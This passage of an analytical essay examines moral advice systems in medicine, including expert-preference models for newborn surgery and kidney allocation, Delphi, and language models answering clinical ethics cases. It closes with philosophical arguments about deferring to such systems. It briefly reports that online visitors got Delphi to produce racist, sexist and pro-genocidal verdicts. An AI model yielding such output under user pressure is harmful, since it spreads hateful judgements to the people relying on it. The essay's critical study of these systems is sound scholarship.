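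A more flexible model would still not show why a factor matters. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed held a patient's past drinking against him because it suggested that he would not look after the new kidney, and others because they thought he was partly to blame for his illness. Both reasons produce a negative weight for alcohol, but a doctor might agree with the first and not the second. The weight for the parents' preference in the newborn model is ambiguous in the same way. The experts may have followed the parents' preference because they thought the decision was the parents' to make, or because they feared that reluctant parents would struggle to care for a disabled child.

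These models can be defended as predictors of choices, since a simple sum may predict well even if nobody thinks in sums. That is a fair defence of the percentage BAIT displays, but it doesn't cover the explanation next to it, which marks each factor green or red depending on whether it raised or lowered the percentage. The colours correctly show what moved the calculation, but a doctor could easily mistake them for her colleagues' reasons.

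The interviews are also limited because the participants were lay people facing an unfamiliar question. Doctors who have discussed such decisions for years may weigh the facts more consistently. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which facts mattered as they explained their answers, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgements. An experiment that records only choices would have treated these people's answers the same as everyone else's.

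### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how reliably one answer represents a person's view. They asked online volunteers to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated patient profiles.

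When nearly everyone agreed about a comparison, individuals gave the same answer about 99% of the time when it was repeated. On controversial comparisons, they departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated comparison.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second study, people took longer over the controversial answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one comparison. They also changed their answers more when the two patients were nearly equal by the participant's own weights. This makes it harder to learn from choices, because close calls also provide the most information about how a person trades one factor against another.

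Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient. In the second study they agreed in about 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more often than models of two different people (73%). But people changed less than the 80% suggests, because each session supplies little data for fitting a model. Even models fitted to the answers of an imaginary person who followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, so about half of the disagreement between models of the same person could come from the fitting.

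Nobody has published the equivalent figures for the newborn dilemma in either BAIT study, which asked each expert about each baby only once. An output of 50% could therefore mean that half the doctors would always operate and half never would, or that every doctor is torn. Asking the same doctors again would distinguish the two cases, since nobody would change their answer in the first, and about half would if everyone were effectively choosing at random. A user has reason to treat the cases differently, because disagreement between doctors calls for an argument about values, but if every doctor is torn, that suggests either choice is defensible.

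*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) also found this instability in a larger sample. The 404 lay people it analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time on average. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. One type of model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the people whose answers and apparent weights both shifted most than for the most stable people. In three of four tests on the unstable group, errors also became more frequent as the training answers got older.

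Retraining the model on newer answers would help only if those answers are better. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired of the kidney questions. A system should learn from their later answers if they had worked out what they cared about and from their earlier ones if they were tired, but the choices look the same either way. Similarly, a paediatric surgeon who recommends comfort care for a hypothetical baby in March and surgery for the same baby in April may have learned from a patient in between, or may have answered at the end of a night shift. Asking her why she changed her answer would often settle this, but a choice experiment doesn't record her reasons.

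## Language models as moral advisers

The newborn model takes only a fixed list of factors about a baby and returns a percentage. With a language model, a doctor could type in everything the team knows about the girl with NEC, ask whether to operate, and within seconds read a recommendation with several paragraphs of reasons. Nobody has to choose factors or recruit experts for the doctor's question, because the moral content of the reply comes from earlier stages of the model's development, most of which the doctor can't see.

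### From text to advice

In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts a language model's billions of weights until the model predicts the next word well. After "The patient understood the risks and refused, so the doctor had to", a trained model gives a high probability to words such as "respect", because similar sentences often continue that way. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to replicate the most frequent patterns in their training data. How often a moral view appears in that data depends on who writes and how much, so a view that is common there could be rare among neonatologists.

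A model trained only this way continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, often on human ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same question, and a second model learns to give each reply a score that predicts their preferences. A common formula is

probability that a rater prefers reply A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Like the doctors' choices in BAIT, these ratings are recorded judgements, but the raters are judging replies. A rater may prefer a reply because it is kind or cautious, without having a view on whether the baby should have surgery.

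Written principles can replace some of the ratings. A model compares or revises draft replies using these principles, and the results become training data. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, note that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists considerations close to those of principlism, including autonomy, protection from harm and equal treatment. Such a list doesn't settle how much each consideration counts in a particular case. Developers can also turn detailed rules into examples. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026) describes 1,278 structured rules for 12 kinds of clinical situation and a program that generates training and test samples from them.

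The last influences on a model's answers are added when someone uses it. A hospital can add instructions that precede every question, and a search program can insert guidelines or past cases, as in the precedent systems described earlier. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much instructions matter on ten open models that a hospital could run on its own computers, including Gemma-3-27B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 400 clinical dilemmas with no ethical instructions, with the American Medical Association's principles, with World Health Organization guidance on AI, and with a short "first, do no harm" prompt. The other nine models then scored each reply on the four principles.

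The WHO guidance raised the autonomy score of nine of the ten models, while "first, do no harm" lowered it for eight. Llama-3-8B did worse on all four principles with the WHO guidance, and its overall score fell from 1.57 to 1.25 out of 2. Replies earn points mainly for discussing considerations such as consent and fair access, so the scores don't measure how often the instructions changed the recommendation itself. But they show that two hospitals could install the same model with different instructions and give their doctors noticeably different advice.

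A language model therefore combines the designs described so far. Its training text probably includes ethics textbooks, casebooks and arguments from internet forums, and later stages add people's ratings and written rules. If a reply recommends comfort care for the girl, the cause might be a phrase common in articles on palliative care, the raters' preference for caution, or an instruction from the hospital. The doctor usually can't tell which. If the reply cites a retrieved guideline, the doctor can check it more easily, but the citation alone doesn't prove that the guideline influenced the recommendation.

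### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried a more direct method in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online), mostly educated white Americans. A user could type "helping a friend" and get "it's good", or "helping a friend spread fake news" and get "it's bad".

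The institute put Delphi online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website had a disclaimer. Users later had to accept terms before they could ask anything. Some answers were merely odd, such as that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was "okay" but spending $15 billion was "wasteful".

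*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat et al., 2021), a response to Delphi, argues that training a morality model on crowd judgements, with no ethical framework, rests on a category error. Delphi turned descriptive data, an average of opinions, into prescriptive outputs. The objection would still apply if Delphi's answers were better.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version published four years later, describes Delphi as a descriptive model that predicts the judgements of US participants. Jiang and colleagues release the data without necessarily endorsing the judgements in it. They connect the project to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to find moral patterns by collecting people's judgements of many cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those judgements, and Jiang and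 colleagues accept that Delphi covers only the first half of this method.

The reply clarifies what the researchers claim for Delphi, but it helps users less, because they still read "it's wrong" rather than "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong". BAIT's percentages avoid this problem because they are worded as predictions about a group.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. They take the gap as evidence that general training gives a model only a limited moral sense. But Delphi was trained on the same dataset that the test examples came from, and it reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the training examples. GPT-3, an older model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, and GPT-4's prompt had none. Part of the gap may therefore come from Delphi's familiarity with how these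 crowdworkers answer.

To measure bias, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and checked whether Delphi agreed that each group has each right. It disagreed in 1.3% of cases, most often about poor and homeless people. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. Extra training examples about justice roughly halved both figures. Delphi learned from examples, but the team also built a version that checks its predictions against rules based on ten moral principles.

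### Answers to clinical ethics cases

Delphi's situations were a few words long and had little to do with medicine. Researchers have since tested general-purpose models on clinical cases. In these tests, the researchers have to decide what to compare the models' answers with.

Professional rules settle some questions. BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026) reports a test on professional boundaries that includes a question about confidentiality under UK medical ethics. ChatGPT 5.2 scored 22 out of 22 and DeepSeek v3.2 scored 21. These results suggest that current models are good at answering questions that the rules settle, but ethics committees seldom meet to discuss such questions.

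For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy and compared language models' answers with the majority answer of five physicians. GPT-4o matched the physicians in 27 cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 26, and Gemini 1.5 in 22, the number expected from random guessing. The team then revised the prompts until it could remove no more disagreements, after which the models matched the panel in 38 to 40 cases.

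The team measured this improvement on the same 44 cases it had used to revise the prompts, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. One of its examples also shows that a better prompt can itself identify the moral problem, which means a doctor who knows to write it has already noticed that problem. In the example, a nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, and a teacher brings her to hospital. When asked whether the surgeon can proceed with non-urgent surgery, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her best interest. It switched to no when the question was whether the surgeon has "the necessary consent and authority", because her parents had not consented.

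*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models gave the same answers as each other and the same answers when asked again. It did not compare their answers with a set of correct ones. Five models each answered 60 yes-or-no cases three times. The cases were typically only 18 words long, and "yes" meant endorsing the proposed action.

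| Model | Yes answers | Cases with the same answer all three times | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 100% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 95% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17% | 100% | 0.83 |

Any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time on average, compared with about 53% expected by chance. All five agreed in 32 of the 59 cases that every model answered, and in 13 of the other 27 the small Llama model was the only one to differ. A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it would repeat its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest stated confidence but never changed its answer, while DeepSeek-R1 had higher stated confidence and changed its answer most often.

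The panel that wrote these cases included no trained ethicist. Mitsuyama and colleagues mention an older study by Balas and colleagues, in which six ethicists assessed GPT-4's responses to eight complex cases and found limits in its nuanced, context-sensitive reasoning. That study is closer to a real consultation, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Chandak and colleagues gave 12 language models and 25 US physicians the same 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each model answered every dilemma ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no more likely to vary where the physicians were divided.

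This contrast is less striking than it looks because each physician answered each dilemma only once, so the study compares differences between 25 people with differences between ten answers from one model. A single physician asked ten times might have been just as consistent. The models also differed from each other about as much as the physicians did, so each one resembles a doctor with firm opinions, although a hospital employs many doctors and may install only one model.

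Chandak and colleagues used a statistical model much like BAIT's to estimate from the choices how much weight each language model gave the four principles. Autonomy received 44% of the weight from the physicians as a group, but only 6% to 13% from GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The exact percentages are sensitive to how someone tags the principles each option promotes or violates. When other physicians redid the tags, the top principle changed for half of the 12 models. GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, though, so a doctor using one of them has some reason to check whether it gives enough weight to her patient's wishes.

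### Asking the same thing in other words

All of these results depend on how the researchers worded their questions. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether she should keep a patient's ventilator on, and a colleague describes the same patient and asks whether he should switch it off. Anyone who thinks the ventilator should stay on will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that leans towards "no" may give that answer to both, advising the first doctor to switch the ventilator off and the second to keep it on.

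In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found stronger biases than in people in most of the models they tested, including GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Their first study compared the models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study reworded the dilemmas so that choosing the same action sometimes meant answering "yes" and sometimes "no". Most models leaned towards "no", while people's answers stayed relatively stable. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

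Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the further training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes the biases. If so, training meant to make a model's replies more acceptable to people also made its moral advice less consistent than human advice.

A newer preprint, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026), argues that the changes in answers are not changes in moral judgement. It summarises the effect with a short formula:

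P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the earlier models. We can read θ as the language model's underlying leaning towards an option, m as the effect of the wording, and s as how gradually the answer shifts between the options. If θ is 1, m is 2 and s is 0.5, the language model chooses the option 99.8% of the time when the wording favours it and 12% of the time when the wording goes against it.

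In this example, a doctor who repeated her question in the same words would almost always get the same answer, while a colleague who repeatedly asked it the other way round would almost always get the opposite one. The repeatability that Mitsuyama and colleagues measured therefore can't rule out this problem. A researcher can separate the model's underlying leaning from the effect of wording and order by asking the question in every wording and order, but a doctor who asks only once can't.

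Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences did not hold up.

Newer models look steadier, at least when a dilemma is reworded. Chandak and colleagues reworded the morally important sentences in their dilemmas and gave them to three frontier models. The recommendation changed in fewer than 9% of cases, compared with 3% when they repeated the original wording. But they reworded the story and kept the choice between two described treatments, so the result doesn't show whether these models would pass the ventilator test. Developers have since released newer models, and these findings may not hold for them.

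### Why the reasons may not explain the recommendation

A professional who asks a language model for advice usually gets a recommendation along with a balanced discussion. For the girl with NEC, the reply might say that the decision is hard, discuss her chance of survival, the brain scan, the burden of an operation and her parents' doubts, and then recommend surgery. Chandak and colleagues found that such replies covered on average 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. Readers can find these discussions useful, and researchers have compared GPT-4's advice with a newspaper ethicist's.

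A language model generates its reply one word at a time, and each word depends on the text before it. Mitsuyama and colleagues asked models for the answer first and the reason last, so each reason had to fit an answer already written, whatever had produced that answer. The reply may therefore not be a record of how the model reached its recommendation, although it looks like one.

Having a model give its reasons before its recommendation helps only partly. The recommendation can then depend on the reasons, and many newer models write out intermediate steps before they reply. But a bias towards answering "no" can also affect the reasons the model writes. In the case of the broken elbow, Gemini gave a sensible reason for each answer. A surgeon who saw only the first reply would have read about pain and the risk of disability, but could not have known from it that a differently worded question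 would bring up consent and reverse the advice.

The same recommendation can also come with different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined seven cases in which all five models answered no, and the models' main justifications differed materially in two of them. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common this is.

Chandak and colleagues came closest to testing whether the moral content of a case drives the recommendation. When they reversed the morally important sentences, 23% of the recommendations changed. Rewording those sentences changed far fewer, so the models were clearly responding to the moral content. The remaining recommendations may have stayed the same because other facts in those cases were enough to decide them. They leave open whether the models represent the four principles internally in a way that causes their decisions.

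A reason can be good even if it played no part in producing the recommendation. If the reply mentions that the girl's scan is better than the team thought, the doctor can check whether it is, as Bakker did. But she can't assume that the model will treat the next baby's scan the same way. She could learn a little more by changing the scan result in her description and asking again. She should use a new conversation, because in the old one the first recommendation is part of the text that the model continues.

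## Whether a system's output is a reason to follow it

By changing the scan result and asking again, a doctor can learn how a language model behaves, but not whether she should follow its advice. The other designs leave the same question open. The most promising answer is the thought that moved Smit to recommend surgery, that so many colleagues were unlikely to be wrong. Written out in full, her argument from peers has three premises:

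- The system correctly reports what most experts would recommend for a baby like this one.
- Each expert is reliable, meaning right more often than wrong about such babies.
- The experts' judgements are sufficiently independent of each other.

If all three are true, Smit has a reason to give the majority's view some weight, but they don't establish how much, or whether she may stop thinking for herself about the girl.

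### Reporting the experts correctly

BAIT comes closest to meeting the premise about correct reporting, because its output is a prediction about a known group of doctors. The Dutch national model's average error of 5.8 percentage points hardly matters when the output is 80%, but an error of that size could misidentify the majority view when the output is 52%.

METHAD matched its labels in only 75% of test cases, and that costs a user more than it may seem. Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time, and METHAD is equally likely to depart from a right label and a wrong one. It gives the right answer when it matches a right label or departs from a wrong one:

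0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

A user who trusted the labels at 80% should trust the program at 65%.

A language model's reply is not a record of any particular group's views. Before a user has reason to follow it, someone would have to compare the model's answers on similar cases with those of a group worth following.

### Fifteen judges and a majority

The other two premises matter because of a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above 50%, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance approaches 100% as the group grows. For 15 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance of a correct majority is

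Σ (from k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15 − k) ≈ 0.79

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 15. With 61 judges, about as many as took part in the Dutch national study, it is about 94%.

If the 15 always give the same answer, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as any one of them. Real groups fall in between. Suppose five doctors come from each of three hospitals and always agree with colleagues from their own hospital. That leaves three separate judgements, and the majority is right 65% of the time.

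A user can't tell from the output which situation they are in. Suppose ten of the 15 favour surgery, which the screen would show as 67% in either situation, and neither option was more likely to be right beforehand. If all 15 are independent, the odds that surgery is right are (0.6 / 0.4)^(10 − 5), or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If the ten come from two hospitals and the other five from the third, the odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

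Having the doctors answer in separate rooms would not make them independent in this sense, because shared training can lead them to the same errors. The experiment can also cause shared errors, because every expert reads the same short description and misses anything important the designers left out. Ten Broeke and colleagues call their own pilot group local and rather homogeneous, and warn of "tunnel vision".

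Their suggestion that a neonatologist and a surgeon answer together would mean that 14 doctors supply seven judgements instead of 14. If each judgement has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority of seven independent judgements will be correct 71% of the time. If discussion raised each pair's accuracy to 65%, the majority would be correct 80% of the time. Pairing is therefore worthwhile only if discussion improves the doctors' accuracy by several percentage points.

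One objection is that Smit would be deferring to people no wiser than she is. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains suspicion of moral deference as suspicion of deferring to an equal. Being equals is a good reason for Smit not to switch when a single colleague disagrees with her, since their two judgements cancel out, but it is a weak reason to ignore a large majority. If 12 of 15 independent colleagues favour surgery and she counts herself as a fourth vote against, the odds are still about 26 to 1 in favour.

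### When the experts share a mistake

Condorcet's theorem also implies that adding experts makes the majority's advice worse when each expert is right less than half the time. If each of the 15 judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time. With 61 such judges, it is right about 6% of the time.

A group of conscientious doctors could be in this position for some babies. If neonatologists share the common tendency to underestimate the quality of life with a disability, they may be right about most babies but usually wrong about those who would survive with a moderate disability. A high average reliability would hide these errors, and these babies are among those a doctor is most likely to want advice about.

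Ten Broeke and colleagues worry that experts' errors could carry over into real decisions, and they acknowledge that conventional guidelines may be less vulnerable to individual biases. They want a group large enough that no single expert has too much influence. One doctor who always chose surgery could shift the output by up to 6.7 points in a group of 15, but by only 1.6 in a group of 62. A larger group reduces the effect of one expert's errors but does not correct an error that all the experts share.

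### What "right" means

All these figures assume that one option is right and that a doctor picks it 60% of the time. But nobody can count past successes in choosing between surgery and comfort care without first deciding which recommendations were right.

According to moral realism, moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. The 60% then has a clear meaning, but its value is unknown. In principle, Smit could learn it without already knowing the answers she needs the experts for. Howell (2012) argues in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that someone can check an adviser on questions she can judge and then trust it on others, or accept other people's word that it is reliable, as most people do with scientists. But the cases Smit can judge with confidence are the easy ones, and getting those right is weak evidence of being right about borderline babies.

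If "right" means whatever most experts would recommend, the majority is right by definition. But Smit wants to know whether surgery is in the girl's interest, and under that definition the 80% would be no evidence that it is.

"Right" could also mean right by the family's own values. The experts would then be skilled at working out what those values imply, as a priest might be when someone asks him how to balance honesty against respect for her parents. Howell compares the priest to a "moral calculator". But BAIT's output doesn't apply the family's values to the case, because its weights come from the doctors' choices and the parents' preference is only one factor among many.

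Part of the experts' judgement is factual. Doctors can build up a track record of estimating how likely a patient like the girl is to survive, and with what disability, and few people object to relying on experts for such estimates. A hospital could therefore ask the experts for forecasts separately from their recommendations, and Smit could rely on the forecasts but weigh them herself. A single percentage for surgery mixes the two, so she can't defer on the facts alone.

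### From "would" to "should"

BAIT's designers call its output descriptive. In the philosophy master's thesis *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*, Vierhout (2024) argues that an expert may still read it as a statement of what she should do. She learns that 90% of the experts in the pool would choose an option after considering the facts and the guidelines. Since she is an expert too, she infers that she would probably choose it, and therefore that she should.

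Both steps in this reasoning are weak. Smit already leans towards comfort care after examining the girl, which is evidence that she is not typical of the pool. Even a correct prediction of her choice would not justify that choice. A doctor who knows that she gives in to insistent parents can predict that she will do so again, without having any reason to give in. Concluding that Smit should make the predicted choice requires another premise, such as that the experts are reliable.

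Vierhout also questions whether the output is purely descriptive. The experts judged invented cases at a distance, so their answers express what they believe they should do, which may differ from what they would do at the bedside, facing the parents. This makes the output more relevant to Smit's question, because it predicts considered moral judgements rather than behaviour. But it is still other people's opinion about what is right, and she can't tell from the designers' careful wording whether that opinion is correct.

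### Whether practice would stop changing

If doctors treat the output as telling them what to do, Vierhout expects practice to become conservative, because the model can only draw on past judgements. She is most concerned about rare and morally serious decisions, such as those about newborns with NEC, where each unexpected decision and its result can teach doctors a great deal. One unusual decision about a torn knee cartilage teaches surgeons little because they see so many cases.

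Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital sees ten borderline babies a year and its doctors depart from usual practice for two of them. After five years they have ten such cases to learn from. If the system reduces departures to one every two years, the doctors will need twenty years to collect ten cases.

Vierhout thinks accountability would add to the pressure. When a child dies, the parents may ask for an explanation, and later a lawyer may too. A doctor who followed the output can cite the experts, but one who departed from it may have relied on experience or on her sense of what the family could bear, which is real knowledge but hard to put into words. A doctor might therefore follow the output to protect herself even if she thinks it wrong. That would be compliance, as with Visser, and the argument from peers does not support it.

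The usual reply is that guidelines and senior colleagues also pull doctors towards established practice, often for good reason. Some departures from it are mistakes that harm patients. Vierhout's argument is also philosophical, and she reports no observations of doctors using BAIT. Her argument does suggest that it matters when doctors see the output. She thinks the system could improve practice as a learning tool, for example by revealing that patients' skin colour had influenced the experts' choices. Doctors who studied the weights in a seminar could criticise them without having to make a decision about a dying patient at the same time.

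### Google Morals

These doubts about reliability would not apply to Google Morals, an app Howell imagines that answers any moral question correctly. Few people mind relying on a phone for directions in New York, but many feel that something is wrong with looking up whether to eat meat.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath uses this contrast to challenge moral realism. In a passage quoted in Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), McGrath argues that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them. Deferring to those people about morality should then seem no stranger than deferring to someone about geography.

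Howell thinks the unease depends on what kind of help the person needs. Relying on someone's knowledge of animal suffering is unproblematic, even if it leads to a moral conclusion. Relying on someone to apply values one already has is somewhat troubling, and adopting a new value on someone's word is the most troubling. Smit can't tell which of these she is doing, because the same 80% could result if the experts know more than she does about how such children fare, are better at applying values she shares, or care less than she does about the burden of an operation.

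Alison Hills describes what is missing as moral understanding. Howell quotes her list of six abilities that someone has when she understands why a moral claim is true: she can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons for the conclusion, and do the last two in similar cases. If Smit has only the percentage, she has none of these abilities with respect to the girl's surgery. When the parents ask why their daughter should have the operation, she can only cite other doctors. If the next baby has the same scan but a failing circulation, she has to consult the system again.

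Howell accepts much of this but doubts that understanding is the whole explanation. He imagines an ethicist who has mastered two opposing moral theories and asks the app which is true. The ethicist can then explain every verdict, yet something still seems wrong with him. Howell also imagines a woman who reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it but can't explain her reasons, and she seems admirable. He concludes that deference leaves out a connection to the person's character. A belief taken from an app may not bring the feelings, motives and intuitions that normally accompany a moral conviction, and it may not fit with the person's other beliefs.

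He still thinks people should often defer if the alternative is doing something impermissible, although it would have been better if they had not needed to. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes a similar reply to Hills, arguing that relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but people would not necessarily do better to ignore it. If Smit doesn't understand why surgery is right, disregarding a reliable source will not give her that understanding. The girl also has more at stake in the decision than Smit does in her own moral development.

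This reply is convincing for a single decision but less convincing as a policy for a whole career. If every young neonatologist learns to recommend whatever the system displays, the hospital will eventually have no independent judgements to build the next version from.

Another objection concerns the deferrer's motive. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, McGrath and Hills both argued in 2009 that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. Howell answers with an example of two children who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. One then tells the truth because the priest said so, and the other because lying is wrong. Only the first has the wrong motive. Similarly, Smit could accept the experts' word that surgery is best for the girl and still recommend it for the girl's sake.

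### Ordinary advice and the duty to avoid risk

Sliwa denies that moral deference is a special problem, because people often ask friends for moral advice and nobody finds this disturbing. Her examples include a couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents to pay more for the wedding. They have good reason to trust a friend's judgement over their own, because they stand to gain from one of the answers.

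Hills distinguishes such advice from testimony. Someone who takes advice examines it on its merits and uses it to guide her own thinking, while someone who relies on testimony just believes it. Sliwa replies that more thinking can make a judgment worse. If the couple reconsider the question after their friend has answered, their self-interest may bias them again. A doctor who has grown close to the girl's parents would have the same reason to trust colleagues over her own second thoughts.

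Sliwa explains the disturbing cases differently. A man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit is disturbing because he doesn't already know, but asking is the best thing he can do. A woman who becomes a vegetarian because one friend says eating meat is wrong makes the mistake of relying on that friend when thoughtful people disagree and another friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa compares her to someone who tries to settle whether a painting is a real Monet by believing one expert when the experts are divided.

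This limits how much Sliwa's defence supports the argument from peers. When an output is close to 50%, the experts disagree about the question, and by her standard neither side's testimony settles it. At 95% that problem largely disappears, at least within the profession. A percentage is therefore safer to rely on than a bare recommendation, such as a language model's advice to operate, because it shows how divided the experts are.

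Sliwa also thinks people can get better at moral judgement through practice, much as doctors learn to read X-rays. The comparison is only partly convincing for the newborn dilemma. A radiologist often finds out later whether the patient was ill, but a neonatologist can follow only the children who had surgery. Those who received comfort care have died, and nobody learns how they would have lived. So experience can correct too much optimism about surgery more easily than too much pessimism. It can still teach her more than most outsiders know about what life with a disability is like for families.

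Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, defends deference on the ground that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. *Moral Deference*, which summarises the argument, concludes that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and even required. If Smit is right 60% of the time and the majority is right 79% of the time, deferring to the majority cuts her risk of a wrong recommendation from 40% to 21%.

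One mistake may be worse than the other, though. Suppose surgery has a 60% chance of being right, but operating wrongly would be twice as bad as wrongly withholding an operation. Operating then has an expected harm of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and comfort care has one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so Smit should recommend comfort care even though surgery is more likely to be right. Someone has to judge separately that one mistake is twice as bad as the other, because the percentage of experts who favour surgery doesn't measure how bad each mistake would be.

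Enoch agrees that moral deference seems "fishy". He thinks this is because moral judgements are tied to emotions about particular things, such as one particular girl's pain, and not just to a general wish to do what is right. He also sees the unease as part of a wider discomfort with opaque evidence in moral matters. That discomfort would extend to a moral advice system that gave only a percentage, which would be opaque even if it were perfectly reliable. Enoch's explanation also suggests that unease about following a system's output doesn't prove that following it is wrong.

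### When an output could replace the user's own weighing

Enoch's argument may give Smit a strong reason to follow the experts, but treating their view as authoritative would also mean she stops weighing the reasons herself. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how subjecting one's will to that of another can ever be justified. The central part of his answer is the normal justification thesis, which, as stated in *The Service Conception*, requires that a person conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intends to be guided by the authority than if she does not. When an authority is justified, its directive replaces her own judgement of those reasons instead of being one more reason for her to weigh.

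Suppose again that Smit is right 60% of the time and the majority 79%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the majority is right about 71% of the time. If Smit overrides the majority whenever she disagrees, she gains nothing by asking. To gain from overriding it, she must be able to identify the other 29% of cases, and a strong feeling that she is right may not be enough.

If Smit lets the output replace her own judgement, she also avoids counting the same reason twice. The output for the girl already reflects her parents' doubts, because their preference is one of the model's factors. If Smit reads 80% and then lowers it in her mind because the parents are unsure, she counts their doubts twice. But she may have a reason that the experts never considered, for example if the girl's twin died after the same operation last week and this has changed what the parents can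 face. The output could therefore replace at most her weighing of the model's factors, and she would still have to decide how much any other facts matter.

Raz's test can have different results for different doctors. A doctor who is right 85% of the time would do worse by following a majority that is right 79% of the time. The result can also change with the type of case, so a system might deserve authority in clear cases but not in cases where the baby is likely to survive with a disability.

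His account is about directives, and BAIT's output isn't a directive. The directive Visser obeys comes from his hospital, so the hospital's rule has to pass the test. Smit is deciding what to believe, so the test applies to her only by analogy. On that analogy, she should let the output replace her own weighing only if she would reach better judgements that way.

On Raz's account, she also has to be able to know that she would do better by following the experts. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises this condition. For moral advice it is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody has a record of how often the experts, or Smit, are right about babies whose cases are borderline. Until someone finds a substitute for that record, she has grounds to count the experts' view as evidence but not to let it settle the question.

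The philosopher Robert Wolff makes a more general objection, that no authority could be compatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets this claim against Raz's account. Howell's discussion of deference suggests the reply that a person can freely choose to defer and remains free to act on the resulting belief or not. This seems right for Smit as long as he can still decide when to stop deferring, but Visser's hospital has made that decision for him.

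### What would justify deference to each design

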